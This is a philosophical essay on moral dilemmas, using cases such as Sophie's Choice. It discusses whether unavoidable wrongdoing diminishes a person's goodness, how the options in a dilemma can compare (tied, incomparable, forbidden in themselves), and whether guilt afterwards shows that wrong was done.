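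Tessman sounds more severe in *Idealizing Morality* (2010), which argues that doing the best she can does not redeem a person when the best is still terrible. It criticizes theories concerned only with what to do next for treating people as though they could always avoid moral failure. That is a good warning against self-congratulation, especially for people in power, but Tessman applies the idea very widely. The campaign group MoveOn asks its members to rank causes such as health care, ending a war and improving public schools. If schools come low on the list, some children will get a poor education, and Tessman says that the members may have failed morally in a way that allows no full recovery. By this standard, almost everyone who has helped to set a budget may have failed morally, so we would learn very little about whether someone is good from knowing that they had failed.

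### Oppression and the traits it requires

Tessman expects unavoidable failures to be especially common under oppression. She borrows Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage, in which an oppressed person is blocked by a wire whichever way she turns. A woman who depends financially on an abusive man may stay with him and so fail to protect her child. Long afterwards, she may still feel responsible for repairing damage that nobody can repair.

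It is plainly unfair that she has to make such a choice. Tessman replies, following Anja Karnein, that the unfairness is between the woman and the man, and that the child, who has wronged nobody, still needs her just as much. Karnein imagines two children drowning and two people able to swim. If one swimmer walks away, the other must rescue both children, even though half the work should have been the first swimmer's. Karnein is right that an unfair requirement can bind someone who is able to meet it, but her example does not show that an impossible requirement can bind anyone.

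*Kant on Moral Dilemmas* (*Kantian Review*, 2022) also connects dilemmas with oppression. It argues that Kantians can and should accept genuine dilemmas, and that the most vulnerable people are particularly likely to face them. Timmermann finds no room for genuine dilemmas in Kant's own ethics, but the point about who faces them does not depend on Kant. If dilemmas make people less good, and oppression causes dilemmas, then oppression tends to make its victims less good than people who live in safety. Many will take this ugly result as a reason to reject the view. Tessman could answer that depriving people of the chance to be good is one more thing wrong with oppression.

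*Burdened Virtues* (2005) examines how oppression affects character. Its title refers to traits that people need to endure or resist oppression but that also harm them. One is the disposition to choose as well as possible when no good action is available, and to feel anguish about what one could not do. In better conditions, the same trait would lead to good actions without the anguish. Another is a disposition to feel anger at one's oppressors. Aristotle thought a good person gets angry with the right people and to the right degree, but there may be no good degree of anger for someone who faces daily degradation. If she keeps her anger moderate, she has to put up with the degradation, and if she is as angry as the injustice deserves, anger may consume her. The Other Journal's *Bearing One Another's Burdens* (2023) takes this to show that the pursuit of virtue can stop people from flourishing,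 as vice and external harm can.

Macalester Bell, who reviewed *Burdened Virtues* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that almost any trait could qualify as a burdened virtue. Arrogance, for example, might help a woman insist on respect when others regularly demean her. Bell also objects that Tessman assumes without argument that great anger is corrosive. Both objections are fair, but for the question about goodness it matters more that a burdened virtue is still a virtue. The angry activist loses some happiness, but she becomes a worse person only if her anger makes her unjust, for instance if she turns it on people who have done nothing. Even then, the cause is usually years of mistreatment rather than a single forced choice.

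### Jackson-Meyer and her critics

The theologian Kate Jackson-Meyer adopts Tessman's distinction in *Tragic Dilemmas in Christian Ethics*. For her, the non-negotiable obligations are to protect human life and the vulnerable. She bases them on the belief that God made human beings in his image, and on the passage in Matthew's Gospel where Jesus identifies himself with the hungry and the imprisoned. In her view, even the best action is a transgression when these obligations conflict.

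A symposium in Syndicate sets out the details of this view. The person must be able to deliberate, know that every option violates one of these obligations, and be forced to choose. If she chooses as well as she can, she acts with what Aquinas called "repugnance of the will", because in a sense she does not want to do what she is doing. Jackson-Meyer thinks she then bears only a "sliver of moral responsibility". Society often shares the responsibility, since unjust institutions create many of these choices. The person suffers moral injury, which means that she cannot fit what she did into the story of her life. Jackson-Meyer recommends that churches respond with shared rituals of lament and penance.

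Mary Doyle Roche tests the account on Paul Farmer, a doctor whose organisation treated poor patients in rural Haiti. He had so few resources that treating one patient constantly meant not treating another. Roche says it at first seems ridiculous to call him culpable, but she accepts Jackson-Meyer's category because it acknowledges that he made these choices and that injustice forced them on him. His case is a problem for the view that unavoidable failures make a person less good, because he faced them every day for years and few people would say he was a worse man at the end.

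Kevin Carnahan doubts that Jackson-Meyer's category of tragic dilemmas has the right limits. After a plane crash, a survivor may have to eat a friend's body or starve. She might be as badly marked as anyone in a tragic dilemma, yet she seems to violate no duty to protect life or the vulnerable. Jackson-Meyer replies in Syndicate that she would consider adding other obligations. Carnahan also asks what the church should say to a Sophie who has come to terms with her choice and feels regret but not guilt. Persuading her that she is partly guilty might injure her further. Jackson-Meyer answers that she is less concerned with ascribing guilt than with helping people who already feel that they did wrong, such as a soldier who was told that killing within the rules of war would be fine and finds that it isn't.

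This answer is humane, but it weakens the claim about responsibility. If the soldier really bears a small part of the responsibility, so does a comrade who did the same thing just as reluctantly and is now at peace. If the comrade bears none, the idea describes how some people suffer rather than what they have done.

Ikuko Matsumoto argues that a person can suffer this injury without any guilt. The United States detonated 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and fallout from the largest, in 1954, contaminated Rongelap Atoll. In 1985, the islanders decided to leave for the sake of their children. They regard their ancestral land as sacred and believe they have a duty to care for it, which they could no longer fulfil. Matsumoto says people like them are not culpable, but were moral agents facing an agonising decision and not just passive victims.

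### Whether diminished integrity is a loss of goodness

The philosopher Byron Williston gives a more exact account of what such people lose. He argues against Williams, Nussbaum and Marcus, who he believes hold that people in dilemmas are blameworthy whatever they do. He thinks such a person cannot help seeing herself as a wrongdoer, but can and should avoid blaming herself. Her act, he argues, diminishes her personal integrity without any corresponding failure of character.

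Williston may be using "integrity" to mean wholeness, a fit between what someone is committed to and what she has done. Sophie is committed to both her children, but she gave one of them up. Williston cannot mean the virtue that keeps a judge from taking bribes, because a judge who loses that virtue becomes a worse person, and he says that the person's character has not failed.

Losing integrity in this sense is different from becoming less good. What Sophie did conflicts with her commitments only because she still has them. If she had stopped loving the child she gave up, the conflict would be smaller and she would be a worse mother.

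One could argue that a fully good person must have a life that matches her values, as well as the right values. We do admire such lives. But suppose a woman has kept every promise until two of them conflict through no fault of hers, and she has to break one. She can no longer say that she has always kept her word, and this may matter a great deal to her, but we would still trust her next promise as much as we trusted her earlier ones. She is less good only in the least interesting sense of the word, which requires a flawless record.

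### Whether misfortune can make a good person bad

Aristotle's followers have a reply to the idea that bad luck threatens goodness. Drum (2014), in *Moral tragedy*, agrees with Aristotle that we should fear wickedness above all and that, unlike disease or poverty, we can avoid it. Aristotle thought it was nonsense to call a good man happy while he was being tortured. But he also thought that a good person can bear great misfortunes nobly, and Drum concludes that such a person can at least keep her peace of soul. Drum also denies that anyone can have a duty to do wrong. Either an act is evil and no one should do it, or the circumstances remove its baseness, as when a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save his crew.

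The Stoics went further, holding that virtue is the only real good and that it lies in how a person judges and chooses. Epictetus, who had been a slave, said that a tyrant could chain his leg but not his will. By the same reasoning, the guard controls Sophie's options but not how she chooses among them.

Drum assumes that a person can always avoid doing wrong, which believers in dilemmas deny. He quotes Foot on brave men who opposed the Nazis and could have returned to their families only by dishonourable means. These men could honourably refuse and lose their own lives, but if Sophie refuses, her children die. The Stoic point is stronger because it does not depend on whether she did wrong. It would be very odd if a guard could make a loving mother a worse person by giving her an order.

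Neither reply shows that her goodness is safe afterwards. White points out that even Plato, whom Nussbaum presents as seeking immunity from luck, thought that good people could change for the worse. In the *Republic*, he warned that watching tragedies can "corrupt even good men, with very few exceptions". The Stoics disagreed about whether a person could lose virtue. Cleanthes thought it was impossible, while Chrysippus thought that drunkenness or melancholy could take virtue away.

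Nussbaum's main example of such a change is Hecuba, the enslaved queen of Troy in a play by Euripides. *The betrayal of convention*, the last chapter of *The Fragility of Goodness*, connects noble character with a childlike trust in other people. Hecuba has entrusted her youngest son to a family friend, who murders him for money. When she finds out, she and her women blind the man and kill his two sons. Hecuba faced a betrayal rather than a dilemma, and she could have refrained from revenge, but grief and betrayal plausibly changed her. Brain Pickings' *Philosopher Martha Nussbaum on Human Dignity* (2016) quotes Nussbaum as saying that injustice can produce "rage and resentment and the roots of bad character", though she insists that the capacity for goodness remains.

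A dilemma could change someone in similar ways. The politician might become more callous, finding a second order to torture easier to give than the first because he has got used to the idea or cannot bear to admit how terrible the first one was. Sophie might give up on being good, deciding that she is beyond forgiveness and that it no longer matters how she treats anyone. Each would then be a worse person in the ordinary sense.

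This is the only one of the three kinds of damage that clearly reduces a person's goodness, and it depends least on whether there are genuine dilemmas. A soldier can become callous through permissible killing, and a mother can despair because she mistakenly believes she did wrong. A dilemma also doesn't have to affect people this way, since much depends on how they respond and who helps them. The argument against Sophie's goodness rests only on what she did, not on what she was like afterwards, so the possibility of later damage does not support it. That possibility does strengthen Carnahan's worry about persuading her that she is guilty, since a person who believes her goodness is already gone has less reason to try to keep it.

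## Whether it matters that the options are equally bad

The options in a dilemma can all be bad without being equally bad, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. Walzer's politician must either order torture or risk letting the residents of several apartment buildings die. Both options are terrible, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally terrible.

The slip can lead to two mistakes about goodness. A politician who took the worse option might say that nobody can complain about what he did, since everything he could have done was wrong. But his options were not equally bad. Someone defending Sophie might say that she cannot have done wrong by giving up one of her children, since neither had a stronger claim than the other. Their claims may have been equal, but it takes a further argument to show that she did no wrong.

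Hursthouse notes in *Resolvable Dilemmas*, a chapter of *On Virtue Ethics*, that philosophers usually describe an irresolvable dilemma in one of two ways: as a choice between equally wrong acts, or as a conflict in which neither of two moral requirements overrides the other. These definitions can hide the difference between options that are equally bad and options that are too different to rank, since neither requirement would override the other in either case.

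### Four structures

The options in a dilemma can be related in at least four ways:

- One option is less bad than the other, as when a driver whose brakes have failed can hit either one pedestrian or five.
- The options are exactly tied, as when the driver can hit one stranger on the left or one on the right.
- The options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. Betraying a confidence and letting someone get hurt may be like this.
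- Each option is forbidden in itself, whatever the alternative. Some people think this of torturing a prisoner and of abandoning a city to a bomb.

An option can be forbidden in itself whether it is equal to the alternative, better or worse than it, or incomparable with it, because that does not depend on how the options compare. Someone might hold that torturing one prisoner and torturing two are both forbidden in themselves, and still think that torturing two is plainly worse.

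### A test for equality

Suppose ten people are stranded on each of two rocks, and a lifeboat can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. If nothing else distinguishes the rocks, the options are tied. If an eleventh person were on the northern rock, anyone who thinks numbers matter at all would say the pilot should go north. One more life is a small difference next to ten, but any difference that matters is enough to break a tie.

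In other choices, slightly improving one option does not settle which to take. Suppose Ana can spare a stranger a broken wrist, which would take 42 days to heal, only by revealing a painful secret that a friend told her in confidence. She thinks hard and concludes that keeping the secret would be neither better nor worse than betraying her friend. Then she learns that the wrist would heal in 41 days, which makes keeping the secret slightly less bad. If the options had been exactly equal, she should now keep it, just as the pilot should go north. But she will surely be as undecided as before, so the options were never equal.

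Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the "Small-Improvement Argument". Let A be keeping the secret when the wrist takes 42 days to heal, A+ keeping it when the wrist takes 41, and B revealing it. Then:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, since if they were, anything better than A would also be better than B.

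The best-known example comes from Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to, so they are not equally good. According to Chang, Sinnott-Armstrong applied the same test to the strength of moral requirements. Chang's examples of hard comparisons include a conflict like Ana's, between the duty to keep promises and the requirement not to cause unnecessary pain.

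Ana may simply be unable to tell which option is worse. Chang notes that Gowans raised this objection against Sinnott-Armstrong, and thinks nobody had answered it properly. One of Chang's replies is that we can hardly be mistaken about some comparisons. A person might find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a cup of jasmine tea, and still find that neither tastes better when the tea is slightly more fragrant. This reply is convincing about drinks, but it doesn't help Ana, because she has no special authority about which of two wrongs is worse.

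Another of Chang's examples is closer to Ana's case. A philosophy department has to decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writing. The members read everything, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. This work gives them positive evidence that neither is better, so they aren't just unsure. Anyone who says that one candidate must be better, or that the two must be exactly equal, has to explain why careful people so often make this kind of mistake.

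Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair of options. Ana would have to tell if the stranger's injury were bad enough, and keep quiet if it were only a bruise. Suppose that a difference of one day in recovery is never enough to turn the worse option into the better one. Then there is some recovery time between these extremes at which keeping the secret is neither better nor worse than revealing it. If the two options were exactly equal at that point, a recovery half a day shorter would make keeping the secret better, and one half a day longer would make it worse. A difference of one day would then be enough to turn the better option into the worse one, which contradicts the assumption, so the options are not equal at that point.

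This looks suspiciously like the old argument that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald. Chang denies that it is the same kind of argument. But *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is vague. "Worse" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, in which case it is neither true nor false that Ana would do worse by keeping quiet.

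The important question for Ana's goodness is whether she has failed to recognise that one option is worse. If one is worse and she takes it, she does something she could have avoided, and her excuse is that she couldn't tell. If the options have only a vague ranking, or none, nobody can truthfully say that she took the worse one.

Chang adds that two things may be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such things "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors could run from that one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. Chang thinks such a small step cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

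This matters to Chang because she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. On a weaker view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with the economist Amartya Sen, a choice is justified if no alternative is better. The weaker view seems right for moral criticism, since a critic who says Ana should have acted differently must be able to name something better she could have done. If so, it makes little difference to Ana's goodness whether her options are on a par or cannot be compared.

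Even if Ana's options are equally bad, it doesn't follow that she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. If she keeps the secret, lets the stranger get hurt, and then reveals the secret, she has done both of the things she had reason to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that if either of two careers is better than neither, a person has a reason not to keep switching between them. A mother in Sophie's position who kept changing her answer might lose both children.

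### Whether Sophie's options are tied

Sophie's options seem equally bad, but the small-improvement test might suggest otherwise. Suppose the guard had promised her son extra bread if she saved him. Saving him would then seem slightly better than before, but nobody would say that the bread settled which child should live. Does it follow that her options were incomparable?

The options may still be equally bad even if adding a piece of bread to one of them doesn't settle the choice, because bread may not count at all when a child's life is at stake. The test works only with an improvement that matters to the choice, such as a second life. If the guard had promised to spare another boy along with her son, many people would think the mother had a reason to save her son, just as the pilot has a reason to go north. So it is reasonable to call the original choice a tie, although a mother might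 feel that not even another boy's life could settle which of her own children to give up.

Each child is irreplaceable, but that doesn't show that her options are incomparable. James Griffin points out that people often mistake irreplaceability for incomparability. Each of the ten people the pilot leaves to drown is irreplaceable, but it is still clear that the pilot should go to the rock with eleven.

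### Wrong by comparison and wrong in itself

Knowing how options compare does not tell us whether it is wrong to take one of them. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Frick explains why with a harsher version of Walzer's case. A terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston that will kill 500,000 people in ten minutes. The only way to make him reveal its location is to torture his five-year-old daughter in front of him. Walzer's rebel leader could stop his own torture by talking, but the girl is innocent and can do nothing to stop hers.

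Many people will say that torturing her is permissible because the alternative is so much worse. An absolutist will say that torture is never permissible, so the agent may let the bomb go off, however awful that is. Frick argues that these opposite verdicts both rest on what he calls comparativism about wrongness, the view that whether an act is wrong always depends partly on what else the agent could do.

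We can see this by adding a third option. Suppose the agent could trick the terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. People who would have allowed the torture will now call it wrong, and the absolutist will now say it is wrong to let the bomb go off. The torture and the explosion are the same as before, and the only change is that the agent has a better option.

On the opposite view, some acts are wrong whatever the alternatives. Someone who thinks this about torture will say that torturing the girl was wrong even when there was no trick to try, and that the trick matters only because it gives the agent a way to avoid doing wrong.

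When options are compared with each other in the usual ways, at least one is always permissible, so there is no dilemma. When they are judged against a fixed standard, all of them can fail. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, makes this point in reply to Earl Conee, who had argued that the nature of morality makes dilemmas impossible. Conee holds that a person is obliged to do only what she would do in every sufficiently good life open to her. Vallentyne answers that "good enough" can have two meanings. If it means something like "at least as good as half the alternatives", some option is always good enough. If it means "breaking no moral constraint", perhaps none is. For example, if a club forbade its members ever to break a promise, a member who made two conflicting promises would have no permissible option. Vallentyne concludes that we cannot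 settle whether morality can also leave someone with no permissible option without taking a view about what it requires.

Frick claims that the most convincing candidates for dilemmas all depend on judging at least one option wrong in itself, but admits that dilemmas could logically arise in other ways. One could say, for instance, that an act is wrong whenever some alternative would have been better for somebody. By that standard, Sophie does wrong whichever child she saves, but almost every other act would be wrong too.

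A dilemma can have no clean option in two ways. Sometimes every option is wrong in itself, which is how people who think Sartre's student faces a genuine dilemma see his choice. In other cases, one option is wrong in itself and the other is wrong because it is much worse. Frick thinks Nagel and Walzer reason this way about torture and bombs. On this reasoning, the torture is wrong in itself, and letting Boston burn is wrong because the agent could have prevented something much worse than torture. It also follows that letting Boston burn would not be wrong if the only alternative were losing New York.

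*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* suggests that philosophers could settle the whole debate by asking whether there can be an absolute prohibition on allowing something to happen. The question is useful in the bomb case because, if allowing things can be absolutely forbidden as well as doing them, an absolutist may have no innocent option, since even refusing to act could be forbidden.

In Nagel and Walzer's version of the case, the agent does wrong either way even though the options are far from equal, so a dilemma does not require equally bad options. Equally bad options do not guarantee a dilemma either. If the only two options are exactly as bad as each other, neither is worse than the other, so anyone who judges by comparing them will normally allow both.

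Which way of judging is better depends partly on what "wrong" means. The argument against Sophie's goodness requires a sense of "wrong" in which blame or guilt would be appropriate, and blame usually depends on the alternatives. When we learn that a driver would have killed five people if he had not swerved into one, we stop blaming him for hitting the one. This favours judging an act by comparing it with the alternatives. Torture is the hardest case for this view, since many people are sure that torturing the girl is wrong before they hear about Boston. But they could be responding to what the torture does to her, and Frick himself argues that the agent can wrong her without acting wrongly on the whole.

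### Saving one or the other

People who judge by comparison have a simple account of ties: the person has a disjunctive requirement to do one or the other. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, extends this to all insoluble conflicts. He accepts that such conflicts can exist but denies that they are dilemmas, because the person's only obligation is to satisfy one of the two competing claims. Michael Zimmerman likewise argues that the requirement in such cases is disjunctive.

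The account is most useful in what Sinnott-Armstrong calls symmetrical cases, where the same moral rule produces two equally strong requirements. When a promise conflicts with a rescue, we can argue that the rescue matters more. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it makes no sense to say that a rule overrides itself. The requirements must be equally strong because a single rule can still favor one side, as it does when there are eleven people on one rock and ten on the other. In the Philosophy Talk radio discussion *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity* (2005), Sinnott-Armstrong called symmetrical cases the most compelling kind of dilemma.

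For strangers, the disjunctive requirement, to save one or the other, seems obviously right. If a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say she does wrong no matter which one she saves. But it would be terrible to tell Sophie that she only had to save one of her children and that she did so.

One explanation is that the swimmer has two obligations whereas Sophie faces two prohibitions. Joining the obligations with "or" gives a real demand, "save the first or save the second", which the swimmer would break by staying on the beach. Joining the prohibitions "do not hand over your son" and "do not hand over your daughter" with "or" gives a rule that forbids only handing over both, so Sophie obeys it by handing over either child or by refusing to choose. A requirement that gave her any guidance would have to tell her to hand over one child or the other, and so to do something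 forbidden.

Vallentyne distinguishes two senses of "obligatory" that help show why logic does not rule out a conflict of prohibitions. In the strong sense, an act is obligatory if it is permissible and no alternative is. Two incompatible acts cannot both be obligatory in this sense, because each would have to be the only permissible one. In the weak sense, an act is obligatory if no alternative is permissible, whether or not the act itself is. If everything Sophie can do is forbidden, each of her options is obligatory in the weak sense, and there is no contradiction. Vallentyne thinks the strong sense is more important, because only strong obligation gives an act a different status from its alternatives and so can guide anyone.

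But the difference between obligations and prohibitions cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose there is no guard, and Sophie's two children are drowning too far apart for her to reach both. She now has two obligations, like the swimmer, but it still sounds wrong to tell her that saving either one was enough. Or suppose the guard orders a prisoner to say which of two strangers will die, and threatens to kill both if he refuses. The prisoner has no special tie to either stranger, but requiring him to name one or the other is still uncomfortable, because he has to take part in a killing. The disjunctive requirement seems strained in Sophie's case both because of what she has to do and because of who the children are to her.

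The claim that the mother was required only to save one child or the other sounds strained, but that does not make it false. It would be callous to say to her while she grieves because it leaves out what she has lost, but it is not meant to describe her loss. Sayre-McCord's argument against moral dilemmas relies on such a requirement, and the best objection to it is still Gowans's, that each child had a separate claim on her.

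The requirement to save one child or the other also implies that a mother who cannot bring herself to name either, and so loses both, fails to do what she was required to do. Zimmerman could rightly say that she has an overwhelming excuse. But people find this disjunctive requirement attractive largely because it lets them avoid accusing victims of wrongdoing, and here it implies that a victim did wrong. It would be more humane to say that Sophie had very strong reason to save one child but was not strictly required to, although that makes it harder to explain why saving a life was optional.

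### Picking and choosing

If either option is acceptable, two people in the same position can act differently without either making a mistake. Hursthouse makes this point about virtuous people. Suppose each of two women has to decide whether to take her father off life support, and only one does. Hursthouse thinks both may have acted rightly, so long as neither thinks the other acted wrongly. This fits her basic rule, since virtuous people might characteristically do either.

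Hursthouse argues in *Normative Virtue Ethics* that virtue ethics can resolve the dilemmas that have a solution without assuming that all of them do. When two people face a tragic dilemma, she might not call what either of them did right, but she could say that both decided rightly.

Van Zyl argues that a virtuous person can act well in a dilemma, but she limits this argument to resolvable dilemmas, which have a correct decision. The argument extends naturally to Sophie, because there may be a correct decision about whether to save a child at all, even though there is none about which child to save.

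According to the blog Atheist Ethicist (2017), Hursthouse says that someone with real virtue would take a decision of this weight too seriously to casually toss a coin, even if nothing favours either option. This is a good objection to casualness, but not to using a coin. The lifeboat pilot might toss one with great seriousness, to give the people on each rock the same chance.

In *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, which is deciding for reasons, from picking, which people do when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, as with identical cans of soup. A person can be indifferent in this sense, having no reason to prefer one alternative to another, even when both matter enormously to her, though it sounds grotesque to say so of Sophie. She had a reason to save one child rather than lose both, so she chose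 to save one, but she could only pick which one.

Ana has a reason for either choice, so she does not have to pick arbitrarily. If she keeps the secret, it is because her friend trusted her, and if she reveals it, it is to spare someone pain. Raz thought that when options are incomparable, our reasons can justify either choice. Sinnott-Armstrong said in the Philosophy Talk discussion that asymmetrical dilemmas force us to choose what kind of person to be. Ana's decision may therefore reveal more about her than Sophie's does about Sophie, but it doesn't make Ana worse than someone who would have decided the other way.

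### What a tie settles

Sophie's options were equally bad, so she had no more reason to save the other child, and nobody can tell her that she should have. The same is true of Ana if her options are incomparable. But if one option is less bad, a person who takes the worse one is open to criticism, even if he could not have avoided doing something terrible.

Whether Sophie did wrong at all is a separate question. Suppose again that the guard will spare another boy if she saves her son, and that she saves him for that reason. Someone who thinks giving up a child is wrong in itself will say she did wrong in both versions. Someone who thinks she did nothing wrong when the options were tied is unlikely to say she did wrong by taking the better one. So breaking the tie gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

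The main views about goodness therefore disagree about all four structures, even when the person takes the less bad option if there is one:

| | Some option is always permissible | A good person can do wrong | The decision is right but the life is marred | A dilemma can damage goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option is less bad | Taking it is permissible, unless an absolute prohibition rules it out, and does not count against her | Taking it may still be wrong, but she can be good and show it by owning the wrong | She decides rightly and is blameless, though the act may be too terrible to call right | She still fails if she breaks a non-negotiable requirement, and her record or integrity may suffer |
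| The options are tied | Either act is permissible, and neither counts against her | She may wrongly fail the person she does not save, but she can still be good | Either decision can be right, and she is blameless | She may fail whichever she picks, with the same possible damage |
| The options are incomparable | Either act is permissible, and neither counts against her | Either act may be wrong, but she can still be good | Virtuous people may decide differently, and neither is at fault | She may fail whichever she chooses, with the same possible damage |
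| Each option is forbidden in itself | An innocent person never faces this | Every act is wrong, but she can still be good | Hard to accommodate, since the act would be wrong even though the choice was forced | She cannot avoid failing, and her record or integrity may suffer |

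## Whether guilt after the choice shows that wrong was done

Sophie will probably feel guilty even though nobody can tell her that she should have chosen the other child, and few people would call her irrational for it. Guilt seems to be the right feeling for someone who has done wrong. According to Frick, many philosophers accept that genuine moral dilemmas exist, despite the arguments against them, because they see no other way to make sense of such guilt.

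### The argument from moral residue

"Moral residue" is whatever remains after the choice, such as guilt, regret, or a duty to apologise or compensate someone. The argument from moral residue goes back to Bernard Williams's 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, which compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose I believe that my sister is in Rome today and also that she is at a wedding in Leeds. Once I notice the conflict, I have reason to doubt at least one of these beliefs, and when I give it up, nothing is left of it. But if I want to spend my only free evening with my sister and also want to go to a concert, discovering that I cannot do both weakens neither desire, and I may sit through the concert wishing I were with her.

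Williams thought that obligations are more like desires in this respect. The one we do not act on can survive, and we feel it afterwards as regret. He objected that theories without real moral conflict "eliminate from the scene the 'ought' that is not acted upon". Marcus also held that guilt is appropriate whichever way a person resolves a dilemma. Applied to Sartre's student, the argument runs:

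1. If he joins the Free French, it is fitting for him to feel guilty about leaving his mother.
2. If he stays, it is fitting for him to feel guilty about not fighting.
3. Guilt is fitting only if a person has done wrong.
4. So he does wrong whatever he does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McConnell later pointed out that the argument from guilt depends on four claims about the student's feelings. The claims are that he feels guilt or remorse after acting, that the feeling is appropriate, that he would also have felt it if he had acted on the other requirement, and that it would then have been equally appropriate.

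The predictions about what the person would feel are easy to believe of a mother in Sophie's position, but the claims about what is appropriate are moral judgements and much easier to dispute. The last of these may not even hold for Walzer's politician. If he refuses to order the torture and the bombs go off, he will feel dreadful, but Walzer says he remains innocent, so it is hard to see how guilt could be as appropriate then as after the torture.

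### Guilt or regret

McConnell objected in 1978 that the argument begs the question. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad. But guilt (McConnell's word is "remorse") includes the belief that one did wrong, and regret does not. If regret is the fitting feeling, it doesn't show that he did wrong. If we insist that the fitting feeling is guilt, we have already assumed the wrongdoing the argument was supposed to prove.

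Edmund Santurri gives an example of intense regret without guilt. An army medic on a battlefield has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, and she does not have enough anaesthetic. She will surely regret the pain she causes, but she will rightly believe that she did nothing wrong. The example also shows that we cannot tell guilt from regret by how much the feeling hurts.

The medic's case is fairly easy because the soldier she hurts is also the person she saves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes a harder one. After a shipwreck, an officer in a dangerously overcrowded lifeboat hits other people's heads and hands with an oar to keep them from climbing in. He saves as many people as anyone could have, and the memory torments him. The entry argues that people who deny real moral conflict would have to tell him not to give it a second thought,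 and that this cannot be the right thing to say.

McConnell can agree that the officer's anguish is justified and call it regret. The case does show that the anguish is a response to what he did to those people and needs no further purpose, such as making him more careful next time.

Defenders of the residue argument could reply that people in such situations not only feel pain but also blame themselves, ask for forgiveness and try to make amends, which looks like guilt. However, Szigeti argues in *Sentimentalism and Moral Dilemmas* that even a perfect description of Sophie's feelings would not settle the matter, because emotions can misrepresent things, as fear does when a barking dog is harmless. Opponents of dilemmas can say that Sophie's emotions are misleading her even if she feels exactly what people ordinarily feel when guilty, while believers in dilemmas can explain any difference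 by saying that the strain has distorted the guilt she ought to feel.

Most of us would find a mother who felt no guilt disturbing, which also lends support to the residue argument. Szigeti replies that having good reason to feel an emotion is different from the emotion fitting the facts. A joke told at a funeral may be funny even though it would be wrong to laugh. Similarly, Sophie may have good reason to feel guilty even if she did no wrong, because she may owe it to her dead child's memory or because it may be better for people in general to feel too much guilt than too little.

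This seems right. We would be just as disturbed by a mother who did not grieve, and nobody thinks grief proves wrongdoing. In both cases, the reason is that she seems not to have loved the child. *Cousins of Regret* doubts that the distinctions between regret, remorse, shame and guilt are very deep. If they are not, both sides have focused too much on what to call Sophie's feeling, and should instead ask what would have to be true for it to make sense.

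### Guilt without wrongdoing

Other critics accept that guilt is fitting but deny that it is fitting only for wrongdoers. This is easiest to see with milder kinds of residue, such as the apology someone may still owe after rightly breaking a promise. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach will probably talk to Belinda afterwards, encourage her and give her some tips out of ordinary decency, even though the choice involved no moral conflict.

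McConnell gives an example in which a driver feels something very like guilt although he has done nothing wrong. Seven-year-old Johnny is sledding down a quiet street when he skids into a busier one and under Bill's car, which kills him instantly. Bill has the right of way, is driving within the speed limit and could not have seen the boy coming.

Bill's guilt is in one way unwarranted, and a friend might suggest that he see a therapist. But suppose he had said that the death was terrible, that it certainly wasn't his fault, and that he owed the parents no apology. This might all be true, but it is hard to imagine a decent person being so detached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the reason is psychological, because our moral emotions respond automatically when we do something that is normally forbidden, and we cannot easily switch them off when we learn that we were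 not at fault.

Williams used a similar driver to explain agent-regret, the feeling Lane also appeals to. A passenger in Bill's car could regret the boy's death as much as anyone, but only Bill could regret having killed him. Williams thought it would be obtuse to tell such a driver that he shouldn't feel bad because the death was not his fault. He also pointed to Oedipus, who is horrified to discover what he has done, although he did not know the man was his father when he killed him. Williams wrote that in the story of a person's life there is "an authority exercised by what one has done", and not only by what one intended.

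Agent-regret is real and important, but it is a poor basis for the residue argument. If a faultless driver can appropriately feel it, then feeling it after a dilemma cannot show that the person did wrong. Williams also noted that someone who feels it must wish things had been otherwise, but need not wish, all things considered, that she had acted otherwise. The lifeboat officer may deeply wish there had been more boats and still think he had to use the oar.

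A defender of dilemmas might say that Bill's guilt is understandable but mistaken, while Sophie's is accurate. People who cause an accident often wonder whether they were somehow to blame, and it may help Bill to hear that nobody could have seen the boy. It would not help Sophie to hear that she could not have saved both children, because she has always known it. Her guilt is about something she knowingly did, so we cannot explain it as doubt about whether she was at fault. But although her guilt has a different source from Bill's, it could still be mistaken.

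### Which dilemmas call for guilt

Patricia Greenspan thinks Marcus applied the idea too widely. One of Marcus's examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients who need him equally. Marcus's view implies that the doctor is guilty whichever patient he saves, which Greenspan (1983) finds implausible. She also says it would be unreasonable to feel guilty about keeping a borrowed weapon from a friend who has gone mad. But she thinks Marcus's view of guilt does fit Sophie.

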